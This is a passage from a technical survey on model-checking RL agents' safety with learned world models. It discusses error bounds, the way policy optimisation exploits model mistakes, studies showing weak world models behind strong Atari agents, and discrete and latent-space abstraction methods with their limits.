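$$x_n = 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51, \qquad x_c = 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.51 = 0.061 .$$

So the real maximum from "clear" is at most 0.061, with no time limit. The bound works well here because the robot's runs end after a few steps. In a task that lasts hundreds of steps, the adversary can act at every step and the bound rises towards 1.

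### What the bound takes for granted

All of this assumes that each code and action has a true row, meaning one definite distribution over next codes in the environment, regardless of what happened earlier. The assumption fails when the code leaves out something relevant about the past, or when the encoder merges "clear" and "near edge". The true rows for "go" from those two situations are 0.5 apart, so any single row is at least 0.25 away from one of them, and more training cannot bring $e$ below 0.25.

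The error limit must also hold in every state that the checked policies can reach, but a test set measures only the average error over the recorded data. An average of 0.001 can hide a completely wrong prediction in one step out of 1,000. That hardly matters for a policy that behaves like the one in the recordings, but a policy that steers towards the mispredicted state will encounter the error in every run. Even a perfect transition table gives a wrong crash probability if the labels are wrong.

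### Why optimising over policies finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true crash probability of 0.05, and the model has learned each action's risk from 20 recorded tries. The probability that a given action has no recorded crashes is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 99%. A checker that searches for the safest policy picks such an action and reports a minimum risk of 0.

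Now suppose that nine of the actions have 2,000 tries each and the tenth has 20. The nine estimates will all be close to 0.05, the lowest typically around 0.043. The algorithm will pick the tenth action whenever its 20 tries happen to include no failures, which is about 36% of the time, although it is no safer than the others. The algorithm favors poorly trained states, without being designed to, because it selects extreme values and those states produce them. A neural network shares what it learns across states, so its errors won't follow these frequencies exactly, but its estimates also rest on little evidence where data is scarce.

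When the checker maximises the crash probability instead, the result tends to reflect model errors that exaggerate the danger. These cause false alarms, which a simulator can expose. Errors that understate the danger are worse because they are harder to discover. If the model predicts safe passage through a region that the training data barely covered, the maximum comes out too low, and no counterexample points to the region.

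Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, describe such a case for rewards. An agent collecting data almost never takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. The region contributes almost nothing to the training loss, so the model can get it badly wrong. In the example, it predicts a reward of 20 there. The best policy in the model then always takes that action and does worse in the real environment than the policy that collected the data.

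Their remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one. They bound the difference between the return (total reward) in the model and in the environment, using only the average errors measured on the old policy's data. The bound depends on a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, and it requires that the new policy take no action more than $1/\gamma$ times as often as the old one did in the same state. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is a factor of 1.01. A model checker's optimal policy normally takes one action with certainty, so it meets this condition only if the old policy already took that action at least 99% of the time. A theorem of this type can therefore justify small, repeated improvements to a policy, but not a maximum computed over all policies.

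A change of policy can also make a good encoding bad. In a small maze that Delgrange and colleagues built, two corridors end in cells where moving right gives the same reward, but moving up gives a large reward in one and a large penalty in the other. Merging the two cells does no harm for a policy that always moves right. PPO merged them and got stuck at a return of about 4.8, while their method kept the cells apart and reached about 8.

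### Strong agents with weak world models

Perhaps a model that has trained an excellent agent must be accurate enough to check. Two studies from 2026 suggest otherwise.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents that learn using a world model: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They froze each finished world model, used the agent's own learning method to train a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and had this policy play 20 episodes of the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

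| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

They repeated the comparison without DIAMOND on the 26 games of the Atari100K benchmark. The new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM.

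This is the published experiment that comes closest to model checking, because it too optimises a new policy against a fixed model. Its results depend on more than the model's accuracy, because a policy can also fail when the learning method never finds the reward. This happened in Freeway, where the agent must cross a whole road before it scores. Each result comes from only one training run per agent, but a drop of about 30 points or more in four of five models is unlikely to be due to chance.

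The generated images support the same reading. Lu and colleagues let an independent Pong player, trained in the real game, act inside each frozen model. Balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-flight, a paddle vanished, and STORM responded wrongly to actions. The rollouts had looked consistent when the original agents' policies were in control, so testing each model only with the agent trained in it would have missed these failures.

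Their explanation is that the model only has to be accurate near the current policy, since new real data keep correcting it during training. They tested this by freezing the models at earlier stages while the policy went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER less clearly, and Simulus not at all, so this explains at most part of the gap. Small objects also contribute to it. Weighting the pixels around the ball more heavily during model training raised the average score of policies trained in the frozen model by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, but the best average was still only −1.0.

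In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) directly measured how accurately world models predict latents. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, the last two with continuous latents, on three simple simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. Each model then received the actions from 1,000 recorded episodes and predicted the latents step by step without seeing any new observations. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the $R^2$ between the predicted latents and those the encoder computes from the actual observations. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon.

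Reward is a poor guide to a world model's accuracy, whether the reward is high or low. On the cart and pole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% after ten steps when it received the true physical state as input, and 63.8% when it received images. TD-MPC2 fell from 97.4% to 29.6%. Yet controllers using either model could solve tasks on which the model's consistency was very low. LeWM showed the opposite pattern. From images, it scored 96.7% after ten steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from the true state.

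Part of the trouble was that the latents captured velocity less accurately than position. Probes recovered positions with errors of mostly 0–7% of a random baseline, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. The label depends on velocity because a robot at the edge is safe when slow but in danger when fast. Adding the true velocities to the images raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score to 80.8% but did not help DreamerV3.

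Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples, not as a law about all world models. The tasks are deterministic and continuous, and only DreamerV3 has discrete latents. A high consistency score is weak evidence on its own, since a collapsed encoder would also get one, so they also test whether the physical state can be recovered.

### Tests for a particular model

These findings leave open how good any given model is, and that takes measurement.

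Held-out transitions are the cheapest place to start. Encode recorded steps that played no part in training and look up the probability the table gives to the code that actually came next. Delgrange and colleagues average one minus this probability:

$$\hat L = \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[1 - \bar P(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \phi(s_t), a_t)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $\bar P$ the learned table. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 33,400 steps give this average to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. It is an upper estimate of the average total variation distance, and in a random environment it can be far too high. A perfect model of the robot's "go" from "near edge" would score 0.5, because it rightly gives each outcome a probability of one half. If a simulator can restart from a chosen state, it is better to try the same action there many times and compare frequencies. For a row with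 two outcomes, 18,450 tries give the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

Small errors can build up over a run even when single steps look fine, so the next test runs a fixed policy the same number of times in the model and in the environment, and compares how often each label becomes true by steps 10, 20, 50 and so on. The runs should start from many different situations, because a model with merged states can match the environment perfectly at the start of a run and be off by a factor of ten in the middle. The test should also include policies that the training agent never used, for the reason shown in the Pong study.

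Coverage can be measured by counting the training examples for each pair of a code and an action. The finite MDP can then be used to compute how likely the checked policy is to use a pair with fewer than, say, 100 examples within the time limit. If that probability is 0.03, treating those pairs like cut transitions gives an interval at most 0.03 wide for this policy. For a maximum over all policies, the interval may correctly be much wider, because some policy probably goes directly to those pairs.

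The last step is to replay the checker's policies in the simulator. If the worst policy crashes in 5% of runs in the model but never in 1,000 runs of the simulator, the alarm was false, and the new runs show which transitions to correct. The policy that is safest in the model needs replaying too. In the example with ten actions, 100 real tries of the supposedly riskless action would produce at least one crash with probability 0.994. Replay can't reveal dangers that neither policy encounters, so the coverage count is still needed.

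A deployed system can also monitor whether its model still applies. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) measure surprise as the KL divergence between DreamerV3's encoder and predictor. In driving and robot simulators, this divergence rose as they added more noise to the sensors, and they used it to decide which sensors to ignore. It is a helpful alarm, but it reacts only after an unexpected observation has arrived, which may be too late to stop a robot from falling off a ledge.

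### Training a discrete model with a measured error

Delgrange and colleagues build the error measurement into the method. They start from a trained agent and learn three things together: an encoder that turns each state into 9 to 16 bits, a transition table over these codes, and a simplified ("distilled") version of the agent's policy that acts on the codes. The guarantee says that, on average over the states this policy visits in the real environment, the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state differs between model and environment by at most

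$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L$ is the average total variation distance of the transitions along the way. It holds for the distilled policy only, and not for the original agent or for a maximum over policies. The environment must settle into a stable long-run pattern under the policy, which tasks with regular restarts do, and the agent must observe the full state. The encoder must preserve the labels exactly, so the method reserves some bits of the code for them. As $L$ comes from samples, the statement holds with a chosen confidence instead of certainty.

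Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) introduced a later version in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*. It trains up to ten times faster, reduces the transition error directly, and predicts the bits one after another, which avoids the impossible combinations that predicting them independently produces. The researchers ran value iteration with $\gamma = 0.99$ on the resulting models to compute how likely each policy is to fail before the episode ends. The last column below applies the formula above to their measured errors.

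| Task | Codes | Measured $L$ | Discounted failure probability | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so these bounds are correct but uninformative. A bound of 0.01 would need an $L$ of about 0.0001. The true errors may be well below the measured ones, because the estimate also counts randomness that the table reproduces correctly. Coarse codes create a lot of this randomness. For example, an object that moves steadily through a cell leaves at a predictable moment, but the table can only give a probability of leaving at each step. This might explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of a thousand.

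Discounting also makes the value lower than the probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 has a weight of only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If all of LunarLander's failures came at step 100, its value of 0.070 would correspond to a failure probability of 0.19.

The method is still valuable because it attaches an error to the model and lets the user see when that error is too large. The models are also small enough for any model checker to handle. But at present the failure probabilities in the table need support from real runs, as they would without the theorem.

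### A sound abstraction over a latent space

Another approach is to construct a table that provably leaves nothing out, instead of learning one. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, December 2025) does this for systems whose equations are unknown. It divides an autoencoder's continuous, two-dimensional latent space into cells, which become the states of the finite model.

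Because of compression, one latent point can stand for many real states with different futures. Reed and colleagues predict a set of next points that covers all of these futures, rather than their average. They use Gaussian process regression, which gives an error margin with every prediction, and add a hidden input that ranges over the possible futures. The program enlarges each predicted set by the error margin and records a transition, without a probability, to every cell the enlarged set touches. If every path from a cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, then, with at least 99.99% confidence, every real run that starts there does too.

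This guarantee covers whole runs of any length, because the error is already included in the transitions and doesn't accumulate. But the assumptions are strict. The system must be deterministic and free of noise, with a controller already in place, so there are no actions to choose. The full state must be observable, though the dynamics may be unknown. The domain, the goal and the unsafe regions must be convex, and the user must know where the system can go in one step from the domain. The encoder must be a convex function of its input, which rules out ordinary image encoders. The error margins are valid only if the dynamics are smooth enough, with a known limit on how fast they change, and there is enough data to fit the regression well.

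| System | Time to build the finite model | Share of the latent space proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions | 8 minutes | over 99.99% |
| 6 dimensions | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 6 dimensions, with an obstacle | 70 minutes | 47% |
| 26 dimensions | 104 minutes | 48% |

The 3-dimensional system spirals towards the origin, and the task is to arrive near it. The 6-dimensional one adds nonlinear measurements of the same motion. The same kind of abstraction, built from data directly in three dimensions, could not prove arrival because some coordinates change so slowly that a cell appeared able to lead back to itself forever. In six dimensions, a coarse grid took 51 minutes and proved arrival only for states already at the goal. The compression saved time and also removed the false loops by mixing slow coordinates with fast ones.

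To remain sound, the method has to leave some safe runs uncertified, because they avoid the obstacle in six dimensions but cross its projection in two. The 26-dimensional system, a robot with 24 distance sensors and a neural network controller, is the closest of these to a realistic agent. But its underlying motion has only two dimensions, so a two-dimensional latent space is enough.

One method handles random environments, but its bound is too weak to use. The other has a strong guarantee but excludes randomness, choice of actions and camera images. Reed and colleagues name noise and controller design as open problems. A Dreamer-type world model does not meet the conditions of either method.

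### Recalibrating while the agent learns

Both guarantees also describe a fixed system, while a learning agent keeps changing its policy and therefore the states it visits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making verification part of learning. As data come in, the agent would update its estimate of the model's error in each region and pass the estimate to the checker. Where the error is large, the agent would plan fewer steps ahead. If the safety margin became too small, the checker could reject a policy update, send the agent to collect data in the critical region, or have the model refined.

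One of Delgrange's examples is a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data contain none of the forklifts that use it, so a checker that relies on the model would approve the route. With a local error estimate, the checker could mark the route as uncertified until the robot has learned more about it. For entirely new situations, Delgrange suggests having a language model write a small PRISM program as a provisional world model. A checker such as Storm would test the program, and the language model would then revise it.

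The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and it acknowledges several weaknesses. Current estimates of abstraction error are too conservative and assume a fixed data distribution. Methods that guarantee safe policy improvement need extensive data and don't scale, and their extension to deep learning still lacks a practical algorithm that acts on the world model. Language models may write inconsistent programs, repeatedly checking those programs may take too long, and errors may grow as the abstraction or the specification drifts.

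The amount of data may be an even harder limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 334 million steps to estimate an average transition error to within 0.0001, the precision needed for a useful bound at $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent would need to collect new data after every substantial change of policy, and in the warehouse it would have to collect some of it around forklifts.
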